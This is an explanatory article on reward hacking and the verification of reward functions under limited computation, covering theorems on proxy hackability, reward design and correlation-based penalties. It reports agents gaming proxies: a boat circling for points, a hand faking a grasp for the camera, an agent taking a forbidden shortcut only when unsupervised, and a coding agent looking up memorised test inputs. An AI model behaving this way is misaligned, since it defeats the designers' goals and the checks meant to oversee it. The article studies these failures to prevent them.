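# Reward specification, verification and reward hacking under bounded computation

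## Rewards, policies and what it means to check them

Reinforcement learning is a way of building software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Designers choose the reward to stand for what they want. It might be points in a game, the share of tests that a piece of code passes, or a rating from someone who has read an answer.

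Reward hacking occurs when an agent gains reward in ways that lower, or fail to raise, what the designers cared about. In principle, the designers could rule it out by checking the reward and the agent's behaviour in every situation the agent might meet. Outside very small environments, nobody has the time, data or computing power to do this, so much of the theory concerns what limited checking can establish. The theory's basic terms come from a mathematical model that dates back to operations research in the 1950s.

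### States, policies and visit counts

A Markov decision process describes an environment in which an agent's actions have uncertain results. It has a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action in each state. It also has a distribution over starting states, a reward for each state and action, and a discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, that gives rewards less weight the later they come. "Markov" means that the probability of the next state depends only on the current state and action.

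A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, in each state. Its return is the total discounted reward it collects on average: a reward now counts in full, a reward one step later counts γ times as much, a reward two steps later γ² times, and so on. Its visit counts record how often, with the same discounting, the policy is expected to take each action in each state. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, write the link between them as

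J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a),

where J(π) is the return of policy π, R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, F(s, a) is the visit count of that pair, and the sum runs over all pairs.

For example, a delivery robot is either at the depot or on the street. It starts at the depot and can stay or move at each step, and the discount factor is 1/2. A step at the depot earns 1 and a step on the street earns 3, whichever action the robot takes, so the counts only need to distinguish states, not actions. A robot that never leaves has a depot count of 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 and a street count of 0. A robot that leaves at once and stays out has a count of 1 for each state.

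| Policy | Depot count | Street count | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never leave | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Leave at once and stay out | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Toss a coin at the start between those two | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| While at the depot, leave with probability 1/2 at each step | 1.33 | 0.67 | 3.33 |

The return is linear in the visit counts. The coin-tosser's counts are halfway between those of the first two robots, so its return is halfway between theirs. If the designer raises the street reward from 3 to 5, every policy's return goes up by twice its street count. Leaving with probability 1/2 at each step, as in the last row, does not give halfway counts or a halfway return, although it is commonly mistaken for a halfway policy.

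Because of linearity, two rewards in the same environment are two sets of weights on the same list of counts. Whether one can mislead an agent about the other is therefore a geometric question, and Skalse and colleagues base their theorems on this geometry.

### True rewards and their stand-ins

The true reward is the function that scores outcomes as the designers would on full reflection. Usually nobody can write it down, so the agent learns from, or competes on, a proxy reward instead. The proxy may be a formula, a set of tests, or a reward model, which is a proxy learned from human or AI judgements.

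Even a designer who can recognise success perfectly may need a proxy. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, gives an example from the dungeon game NetHack. A player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and returning to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but wins are so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning learns nothing. Researchers therefore commonly train agents on the game's score, which also increases when they kill monsters and collect gold. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly.

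Direct human judgement is also a proxy. Dharna and colleagues describe an experiment in which people watched a robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was grasping an object. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the only angle the judges had. The researchers fixed this fault by adding visual cues for depth.

In a laboratory, the experimenter can write both the reward and the performance function. For *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of small grid environments, each with a reward that the agent observes and a performance function that it never sees. If the two functions are identical and the agent still fails, the fault lies in learning or generalising, and Leike and colleagues call this a robustness problem. If the functions differ, they call it a specification problem. *Reward Hacking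 in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in these gridworlds and again found that optimising the observed reward reliably raised it but did not improve hidden performance and sometimes made it worse. Outside such toy environments, as Leike and colleagues concede, the performance function exists only implicitly, in the behaviour the designer hopes for.

### The boat that did not finish

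The standard example of reward hacking comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people understand the aim of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, as finishing quickly and ahead of the others, but players score by hitting targets along the route. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect progress in the race and trained an agent on it. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Despite catching fire, hitting other boats and going the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

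The learning itself had worked. Longer or better training on the same score would, if anything, have made the boat circle more reliably. In Leike and colleagues' gridworld version, the boat earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction, and an episode lasts 100 steps. Stepping on and off one arrow earns this reward 50 times, as often as completing laps does, while the hidden performance function, which counts net clockwise motion, stays near zero.

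One diagnosis is that the reward had the wrong form. DeepMind (2020) notes that shaping rewards, which are given for intermediate progress, can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward assigns a number, called a potential, to each state and rewards the change in potential, so that (leaving discounting aside) a boat that returns to where it started earns nothing from the trip. In the lagoon, the boat earned a reward for every circuit. Dharna and colleagues draw the broader lesson that reading the reward function alone could not have revealed the fault, because the same score would probably not have produced the circling with a different layout of targets or no lagoon. Anyone checking a reward therefore has to check it together with the environment.

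Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general observation that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The usual explanation is that the measure tracked the goal under ordinary conditions, but strong optimisation leads away from those conditions.

### Three questions that come apart

It helps to ask separately whether the reward is right, whether the agent pursues it, and whether the resulting behaviour is acceptable. In CoastRunners, the reward was wrong and the agent pursued it thoroughly.

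*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained to reach a coin in CoinRun, a platform game. During training, the coin always lay at the far end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the enemies skilfully, but it missed the coin and carried on to the end. The reward for reaching the coin was what the researchers wanted, but the agent had learned a different goal that coincided with it throughout training. Placing the coin at random in some training levels made the failure rarer. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues stress that this can happen even when the specification, the written or learned statement of what the agent should do, is correct.

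The distinction is less clear than the two games suggest. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says that an agent can learn a wrong goal when several goals fit the specification equally well on the training data. By that standard, CoinRun's specification was incomplete, because no training level distinguished "reach the coin" from "reach the end". Whether the reward counts as correct depends on whether "the reward" means the formula alone or the formula together with the situations the agent was trained in.

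Judging the behaviour directly avoids some of this. An agent may act well despite a flawed reward because it never finds the flaw, and it may do damage while learning even if its reward is perfect. But an observer sees only a sample of behaviour, which may be unrepresentative. In one environment from Leike and colleagues, an agent can take a shortcut across a tile. It loses 30 points for doing so if a supervisor is present, which happens in half of all episodes, and nothing otherwise. The agent can tell whether the supervisor is present. The policy with the highest visible reward takes the long way round when supervised and the shortcut when alone, so an inspector who watched only supervised episodes would find no fault.

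*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international meeting of scientists, uses systems engineering terms to separate validation ("did I build the right system?") from verification ("did I build the system right?"). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still treats them as separate tasks. Verification means establishing, with a stated degree of certainty, that a reward or an agent meets a specification. The verifier may be a person, a program or another model. For example, the CoastRunners boat would have passed verification if the specification had been "achieve a high score".

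### An argument from 2016

Half a year before the CoastRunners post, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) argued in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that such failures would become more common. They expected the chance of a viable hack to rise steeply with the complexity of the agent and its available strategies, just as the chance of a bug rises with the complexity of a program. They listed several routes to a hack. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes. A learned reward may be absurdly high for some inputs that nobody examined. And because the reward is always computed by a physical system, an agent that can reach the sensor or the circuit could tamper with it. They allowed that such problems might not arise in the simple systems of the day, or that designers could fix them as they appeared.

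The argument came with examples but no measurements. A decade later, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) partly tested it by giving coding agents 30 programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, but not other tests that combined those features. *SpecBench* measured reward hacking as the difference between the pass rates on the two sets of tests. The 90th percentile of that gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, though with a lot of scatter (R² = 0.21). *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) likewise found, in text-based games, that the rate of hacking rose with task difficulty for most of the five models it tested.

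The part of the argument about tasks and environments therefore has some support. The part about agents has less support from *SpecBench*, where stronger models had smaller gaps, although none had a gap of zero. That result is limited evidence, however, because a weak model that tries and fails to make its features work together also shows a gap, so the measure mixes hacking with incompetence.

### What a limited checker can spend

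Suppose an agent has to write a function that takes a string of 64 bits (zeros and ones) and returns an answer. Graders run the function on 1,000 tests, and the agent's reward is the share it passes. The true reward depends on what the function does on all 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so the tests cover roughly one input in 18 quadrillion. A machine checking a billion inputs a second would need about 585 years to get through them all, and a 65th bit would double that. The estimate also assumes that someone can supply the right answer for each input.

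A table of 1,000 stored answers would get full marks without any understanding of the task. Zhao and colleagues found an agent that used a similar method, a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs.

Bounded computation means that the agent and the verifier have limited resources, and theorems differ in which resource they count. Time is the number of computing steps, as in the 585 years. Samples are situations drawn at random from some source, such as 1,000 inputs from the logs of real use. Queries are questions the verifier chooses, such as running the function on an input that looks risky or asking an expert for the right answer. Messages are what the parties send each other, such as the agent's argument that its function is correct and the verifier's objections.

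Amodei and colleagues had samples and queries in mind when they wrote of a limited "oversight budget". Their cleaning robot's real objective might be how satisfied the user would be after inspecting the office for several hours, which nobody can do after every training run. They proposed giving the agent the real reward on a small fraction of episodes, chosen either at random (samples) or by the agent (queries), and using something easy to measure, such as visible dirt on the floor, as the reward for the rest.

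Complexity theory sorts problems by how the cost of solving them grows with the size of the input:

- P contains the problems that a program can solve in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in the input size, such as finding the best policy in a Markov decision process whose states and probabilities are all written out in a list.
- NP contains the problems where every "yes" has a short proof that a program can check quickly, such as "does this function return a wrong answer on some input?", provided that running it and recognising a wrong answer are both quick.
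- coNP contains the problems where every "no" has such a proof, such as "is this function right on all inputs?", which a single counterexample refutes.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs, such as deciding whether the first player can force a win in a board game of polynomially bounded length.
- An undecidable problem is one that no program can answer correctly in every case, whatever its time and memory, such as whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

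Most researchers believe that the hardest problems in NP, coNP and PSPACE lie outside P, but nobody has proved it. These classes describe worst-case difficulty, and particular cases can be much easier. If the 64-bit function only has to reverse the order of its input's bits, a proof of a few lines can cover all 2⁶⁴ inputs without any tests. Verification becomes difficult when a function has no such regularity, or when nobody has managed to write down its specification.

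## When optimising a proxy reward can lower the true reward

Checking an agent's behaviour would matter less if designers could choose a proxy that is safe to optimise however far the agent goes. Skalse and colleagues asked when such a proxy exists. Under their definition, two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

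A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still give equal returns to two policies that differ in true return.

A pair of rewards is unhackable if the two are equivalent, meaning they rank all the policies in the set identically, or if either is trivial, meaning every policy gets the same return from it. Neither case helps a designer, who cannot write down the true reward and gains nothing from training on a trivial one.

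One example from the paper is a robot that can clean any combination of attic, bedroom and kitchen. If each room is truly worth 1, a proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms but earns less true reward. Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. A proxy that gives 1 per room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic and bedroom scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the kitchen alone (2 against 1) but is truly worth less (2.5 against 3).

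These results assume that the robot either always or never cleans a given room. If it can also act at random, even the proxy that ignores only the kitchen fails. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen gets 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward. Switching to cleaning just the attic, half the time, raises its average proxy reward to 0.5 but lowers its average true reward to 0.5.

### Two proxies and three policies

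The delivery robot from the previous section shows why randomness matters. Suppose it can now also visit the customer's door and can move between any two places in one step. It still starts at the depot, and the discount factor is still 1/2, so its visit counts always add up to 2. The true reward per step is 0 at the depot, 1 on the street and 2 at the door. Proxy A gives a reward of 1 anywhere outside the depot. Proxy B gives 2 on the street and 1 at the door.

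| Policy | Depot count | Street count | Door count | True return | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never leave | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go to the street and stay | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Go to the door and stay | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

If these three policies are the only ones available, Proxy B is hackable because it ranks the street above the door. Proxy A is unhackable because, although it ties the street and the door, it doesn't reverse the true reward's ranking of any two policies.

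Suppose the robot instead picks its next place at random at every step, going to the depot with probability 0.2, the street with 0.4 and the door with 0.4. Its counts for these places are then 1.2, 0.4 and 0.4, its true return is 1.2 and its return on Proxy A is 0.8. Changing the probabilities to 0.19, 0.43 and 0.38 raises the Proxy A return to 0.81 but lowers the true return to 1.19. Proxy A is therefore also hackable if the robot can randomise.

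### Why a small harmful change nearly always exists

The main theorem of Skalse and colleagues generalises this example to any environment with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of policies that contains an open set. Roughly, this last condition means that the set includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are sufficiently close to it. On such a set, two non-trivial rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent. The proof, slightly simplified, has three steps.

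1. Start from a policy inside the open set. It takes every action with some probability in every state, so its visit counts determine it completely: the probability of an action in a state is that pair's count divided by the state's total count. It follows, by a standard theorem of topology, that small changes of policy can move the counts a little way in every direction the environment permits. (Some directions are impossible for any policy. The robot's counts, for example, must still add up to 2.)

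2. The return is a dot product, the sum of reward times visit count. Each reward therefore acts as an arrow in the space of counts, and moving the counts by v changes the return by R · v. Only the part of the arrow that lies along permitted directions matters. Call these parts r₁ and r₂. Neither is zero, because neither reward is trivial.

3. If r₁ and r₂ point the same way, the rewards rank all policies identically and are equivalent. Otherwise, shrink both arrows to length 1 and let v be the first minus the second. If θ is the angle between them, moving along v changes the first return in proportion to 1 − cos θ, which is positive, and the second in proportion to cos θ − 1, which is negative. By step 1, some policy in the set achieves a small enough move of this kind, so the pair is hackable.

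The only non-trivial proxies that can be optimised without risk of lowering the true reward are positive multiples of the true reward, with or without added terms that shift every policy's return equally, such as potential-based shaping.

The theorem still applies if training produces only policies with nearly the highest return, or only nearly deterministic ones, because both of these sets contain open sets. Skalse and colleagues apply the theorem to the common plan of giving an AI system a narrow task and leaving broader human values out of its reward. If the true reward includes those values, the narrow reward is a hackable proxy for it. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting and then validating the policy itself before deployment.

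### Finite sets of policies

The proof relies on small steps between policies, which a finite set of policies doesn't allow. Finitely many policies have only finitely many differences in visit counts, so a designer can rotate the arrow of the true reward slightly without changing the order of any two policies. If the designer keeps rotating it towards the opposite arrow, some pair of policies must eventually swap places, and they tie just before they swap. The reward at that first tie doesn't reverse the order of any pair, so it is unhackable with respect to the true reward but not equivalent to it. In the three-policy table, Proxy A is at such a tie and Proxy B is beyond it.

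Every reward on a finite set of policies has a non-trivial, non-equivalent, unhackable partner, provided that the policies' lists of visit counts do not all lie on one line. Skalse and colleagues required only that at least two of the lists differ, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added the condition about the line. Two policies are enough to show why it is needed. A non-trivial proxy either ranks them as the true reward does, and is equivalent, or ranks them the other way, and is hackable. More generally, when the lists lie on a line, every difference between them is a multiple of a single difference. As the reward is rotated, the first tie is therefore between all the policies, and the reward at that point is trivial. The earlier robot with only a depot and a street had this problem, provided that rewards depend only on where it is. When the lists are not collinear, the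 designer can always choose a rotation that avoids the trivial rewards. The correction does not affect the main theorem.

A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so a designer could in principle escape the theorem by forbidding randomness. However, there may be little room to simplify the reward. In an environment with two states and two actions, Skalse and colleagues found rewards for 12 of the 24 conceivable orderings of the four deterministic policies. In each of the 12, a simpler reward could tie exactly one pair of policies before becoming trivial. The number of deterministic policies also grows quickly, reaching 2⁶⁴ with 64 states and two actions in each. The existence proof starts from the true reward and rotates it, so it does not help a designer who does not have the true reward.

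### What a safe reward costs to compute

Suppose the designer has a written reward and a list of the unacceptable actions in each state. The problem is then to adjust the reward so that an agent optimising it avoids those actions. Unlike unhackability, this aim concerns only the policies that rank highest under the reward. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, studied how hard it is to do this with the smallest possible change to the reward.

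In their setting, the agent may adopt any deterministic policy whose return under the new reward is within ε of the best. Every such policy must be admissible, meaning it takes only acceptable actions in the states it visits. The penalty for changing the reward is the Euclidean distance between the old and new rewards (the square root of the summed squared differences over all state-action pairs). In general the designer also wants the agent to do well on the original reward, but the problem is hard even without that goal.

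Write |S| and |A| for the numbers of states and actions. For any constant p between 0 and 1, Banihashem and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to tell apart the cases where the cheapest change costs at most ξ from those where it costs more than

ξ × √((|S| × |A|)^(1 − p)).

This holds for any fixed ε above 0 and any fixed discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. So unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time method can always find a change whose cost is within that factor of the minimum. With 10,000 state-action pairs and p close to 0, the factor is close to 100.

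The difficulty comes from choosing among the admissible policies, of which there can be exponentially many. Once the designer has picked one policy to make optimal, an efficient algorithm can find an approximately cheapest reward for it. Banihashem and colleagues therefore replace the original problem with a surrogate, in which the designer picks one admissible policy and a reward under which every near-optimal policy behaves like it in the states it visits. The best solution to the surrogate is always admissible, and its objective exceeds the true optimum by at most

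(ε / μ_min) × √(|S| × |A|),

where μ_min is the smallest positive share of discounted time that any deterministic policy spends in any state. If some policy reaches a state only rarely, μ_min is tiny and the guarantee is weak. The surrogate is also NP-hard to solve, or even to approximate well.

The problem is easy when actions do not affect the next state. The designer can then treat each state separately, raising the reward of the best acceptable action and capping the others just below it. For the general case, Banihashem and colleagues use local search. Their algorithm starts from the admissible policy with the highest original return, forbids one of that policy's actions in one state, finds the best policy that remains, and keeps the change if it improves the combined measure of cost and performance.

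They tested the method in three small navigation environments. Lower values of this measure are better. In an environment with a cliff, the search did not improve on its starting value of 1.59. It cut the value from 14.96 to 3.82 in an environment where an attacker might hijack certain actions, and from 9.46 to 7.92 in one where the agent should keep off the grass. The method needs a table of all states, so it does not extend directly to large environments.

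The hardness result applies only to finding the smallest change to the reward. If a large change is acceptable, the designer can subtract a big enough penalty from every unacceptable action, and every near-optimal policy will avoid those actions if any admissible policy exists. This takes almost no computation, but it requires a list of the unacceptable actions, which the setting of Banihashem and colleagues supplies in advance.

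### Is the definition too strict?

If nearly every proxy is hackable, a designer learns very little from finding out that a particular proxy is. In the robot example, the arrows for the true reward and Proxy A are 30 degrees apart, and one in six possible directions of change raises one return and lowers the other. For Proxy B, the angle is 60 degrees and the share is one in three. Even an angle of one degree would make a proxy hackable.

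Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is "arguably too strict". It is symmetric, so it also counts policies with low proxy return and high true return. They give the example of a dishwashing reward that undervalues solving climate change, which is not a concern because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to do that. Simple behaviours with low proxy return and high true return are more worrying. If the agent passes through them early in training, the true return may be high at first and then fall as training continues. They suggest counting only reversals above some size, or weighting reversals by how likely they are to occur during training.

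*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* follows the first suggestion for a related problem, in which the reward is correct but the agent plans in an inaccurate simulator. Without a tolerance for small reversals, the impossibility theorem carries over: on any policy set that contains an open set, two simulators either rank all policies alike, or one of them is trivial, or some pair of policies swaps places. With a tolerance, there is a safe range. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the simulator's probabilities for the next state are off by at most δ (in total variation distance, the largest error for any group of next states). Then no two policies are in opposite orders by more than ε in both the simulator and reality, as long as

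1 / (1 − γ) < √(ε / δ).

The left-hand side is the effective planning horizon. The reversal this bound permits grows with the square of the horizon, so with an error of 0.01 and a tolerance of one step's full reward, the agent can safely plan about ten steps ahead.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a reference policy to define both what makes a proxy reasonable and how bad the outcome must be to count as reward hacking. A proxy is reasonable if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The paper includes this condition because optimising the exact negative of the true reward would also lower the true return, but nobody would call that reward hacking. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for a reasonable proxy gets a lower true return than the reference policy, and the proxy is hackable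 if this happens for some policy that is optimal for it.

In their traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars share a road with human drivers, and the true reward is the negative of total commuting time. Under ordinary human driving, higher average speed goes with shorter commutes, so average speed is a reasonable proxy. When the researchers optimised it, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps. Traffic on the highway sped up while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

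Under this definition, whether optimising a proxy counts as hacking depends on the baseline policy. The random delivery robot with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 has a true return of 1.2. Optimising Proxy B sends the robot to the street for a true return of 1, which counts as hacking. If the random robot had stayed at the depot more often, with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, its true return would be 0.6, and the same street policy would count as an improvement.

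### A bound on the damage

The correlation also yields a guarantee, which Laidlaw and colleagues derive as follows. Let m be the optimised policy's visit counts, rescaled to add up to 1, and let m₀ be the reference policy's counts, rescaled the same way. Let P be the proxy reward and T the true reward, each standardised by subtracting its average under the reference policy and dividing by its standard deviation under that policy.

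1. Write P = rT + E, where E is the error, the part of the proxy that the true reward does not predict. Under the reference policy, E has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 − r².

2. Under the optimised policy, the average of E is the sum of (m − m₀) × E over all state-action pairs. Divide the first factor by √m₀, multiply the second by it, and apply the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality (a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths). The average error is then at most √(1 − r²) × √χ², where χ² is the sum of (m − m₀)² / m₀. This quantity is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' visits.

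3. The proxy gain equals r times the true gain plus the average error. Rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations. The bound requires that the optimised policy visit only states the reference policy sometimes visits.

For Proxy A and the 0.2/0.4/0.4 robot, r is about 0.92. Two policies that never return to the depot achieve the same, maximal return on Proxy A:

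| Policy | Proxy gain | χ² | Guaranteed true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street or door at random, half each | 0.204 | 0.042 | at least 0.134 | 0.188 |
| Street only | 0.204 | 0.667 | at least −0.129 | −0.125 |

These policies score the same on the proxy but differ in divergence, so Laidlaw and colleagues propose maximising the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to √χ². The penalty weakens as the correlation r rises. They show that a worse proxy does not promise larger true gains, despite the factor 1/r, because the guaranteed gain can never exceed √χ² times (1 − √(1 − r²)) / r. This multiplier is about 0.63 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.15 for a correlation of 0.3.

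Maximising the bound cannot lead to reward hacking, because copying the reference policy always gives a guaranteed gain of zero. But for every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct an environment where no policy has a positive guaranteed gain, even though some policy improves both the proxy and true returns.

### Why chi-squared, and why visits

Developers who train language models on human judgements already penalise distance from a reference policy, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. The bound suggests using a different divergence and applying it to something other than action probabilities.

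If a policy visits a situation k times as often as the reference policy does, each visit adds k − 1 to the chi-squared divergence (χ²) but only log k to the KL divergence. The faster growth of χ² matches the damage that the proxy's error can do. Suppose the proxy's correlation with the true reward is 0.6 and all of its error is in one situation that makes up a millionth of the reference policy's visits. The error there can be as large as 800 standard deviations, so a policy that spends 1% of its time there gains 8 standard deviations of worthless proxy reward. The KL divergence between the two policies' visits is only about 0.08, but χ² is about 100, and the penalty in the bound, √(0.64 × 100), is also 8.

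Comparing policies by their actions can also miss large differences in the states they reach. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a simulation of insulin dosing in which a policy gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy because the proxy reward deducts the drug's cost. The actions stay similar at each step, but the patient's glucose drifts far out of the healthy range. The researchers prove that no penalty from a broad family based on action probabilities, which includes KL and chi-squared, can guarantee in every environment that true return won't fall. Comparing actions is equivalent to comparing visited states for a chatbot that gives a single answer, but not for an agent that works over many steps.

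Visits are harder to compare than actions because nobody can compute their frequencies directly in a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the two policies' visits and use its output to estimate the ratio of their visit frequencies. During training, they subtract a penalty based on this ratio from the proxy reward.

They tested the method in five environments: traffic, insulin dosing, a pandemic simulator whose proxy left out the political cost of restrictions, a language model trained on a learned reward, and a gridworld where a robot gets proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better.

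| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on state-action visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
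| Chi-squared on state-action visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, optimising the proxy gave a lower true reward than the reference policy in every environment. Penalising visits made the biggest difference in insulin dosing, where it recovered most of the improvement available from training on the true reward. Penalties on actions recovered none of it. In the pandemic simulator, even the penalty on visits recovered only about a tenth of the available improvement.

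The evidence for chi-squared over KL is weaker. In the language-model test, the difference was smaller than the spread between KL runs. When the researchers compared only the states visited, not the actions, KL did better in both the traffic and pandemic simulators, though its traffic results varied enormously between runs. The language model's "true reward" was also only a larger reward model, which the researchers found could be hacked too. Each figure comes from the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, which a designer without access to the true reward could not identify. However, chi-squared penalties on visits worked over a wider range of strengths than penalties on actions.

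### Whether an agent would find the hack

None of these theorems describes how an agent searches for a policy. Skalse and colleagues ask only whether a harmful change of policy exists. Laidlaw and colleagues define a hackable proxy by its optimal policies, which an agent with limited time may never find. Banihashem and colleagues consider the designer's computing time, but they assume that the agent finds a near-optimal policy.

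A hackable proxy may therefore do no harm in practice. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed proxies for nine settings and saw hacking in five. But relying on the agent's limits is risky because training can improve suddenly. Skalse and colleagues also cite a simulated running robot that, with better-tuned training, learned a cartwheel that far outperformed earlier gaits and broke the simulator. Guarantees that do not depend on how the agent searches still hold after such an improvement. An unhackable proxy stays unhackable however much computing power the agent has, and the correlation bound applies to any policy that meets its conditions, however the agent found it.

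The designer's limits are harder to ignore. The bound depends on the correlation r, and to estimate r the designer has to score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour by the true reward. In the earlier example, a sample of 1,000 visits would miss the one-in-a-million situation 99.9% of the time. If it did, the proxy would look almost perfectly correlated with the true reward, and the designer would set the penalty close to zero.

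## What happens when an evaluation measures only some qualities

A checker who samples behaviour can miss a rare situation, but an evaluation can also leave out something that matters in every situation. Suppose the designers of a medical chatbot value N qualities in an answer, including completeness, accuracy and brevity, but their evaluation scores only K of them. An agent with limited effort (for a language model, limited computation) that optimises the score will move effort from the unscored qualities to the scored ones. The theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies that such a score is nearly always hackable. Economic models also predict which qualities will suffer and, under further assumptions, how much.

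### Paying teachers by test scores

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test. In 1989, a teacher in South Carolina went further and gave her geography students answers to the statewide test to improve her own rating.

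In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks at a personal cost C. The employer sees only noisy signals of that effort, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of signal. Suppose there are two tasks and only the first gives a signal. The best bonus is then

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂ / C₂₂,

divided by a positive number that grows with the noise and with the worker's dislike of risk. B₁ and B₂ are the employer's benefits from a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is how much extra effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how much extra effort on the second task raises its own marginal cost. If the tasks compete for the worker's attention, each unit of effort added to the first displaces C₁₂ / C₂₂ units from the second. When the displaced effort is worth more than the added effort, the employer should pay no bonus for the first task, or even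 a negative one, however precisely it can measure the results.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also describe a building contractor whose customer can measure how punctual the work is but not how carefully it is done. The contractor is content to do a certain amount of work without a bonus and finds effort on punctuality and effort on care equally burdensome. The job is worthless if done without care. Any bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to put all their effort into punctuality, so the customer does best to pay a fixed price.

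Their other main remedy is to split the work. One employee takes the tasks that are easy to measure and gets strong incentives, while another takes the rest and gets weak ones. This works only when the tasks can be done separately. A chatbot's designers can't easily have one system make an answer complete and another make it brief.

*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) with bringing this line of thought to AI by treating a reward model as an incomplete contract, one that doesn't specify what should happen in every case. That work was mostly conceptual, but a formal model followed soon afterwards.

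### When leaving something out does serious damage

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the world by L attributes, all of which a human wants to increase. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all be high at once, and each has a minimum value. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only J < L of the attributes, and it keeps increasing the proxy until it approaches the highest feasible value. The model assumes nothing else about how the robot works.

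Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The proxy counts only ad revenue and engagement quality. The table follows a feed that starts with values of 2, 2, 6 and 6.

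| Stage | Ad revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.74 | 3.74 | 6 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| All four equal | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

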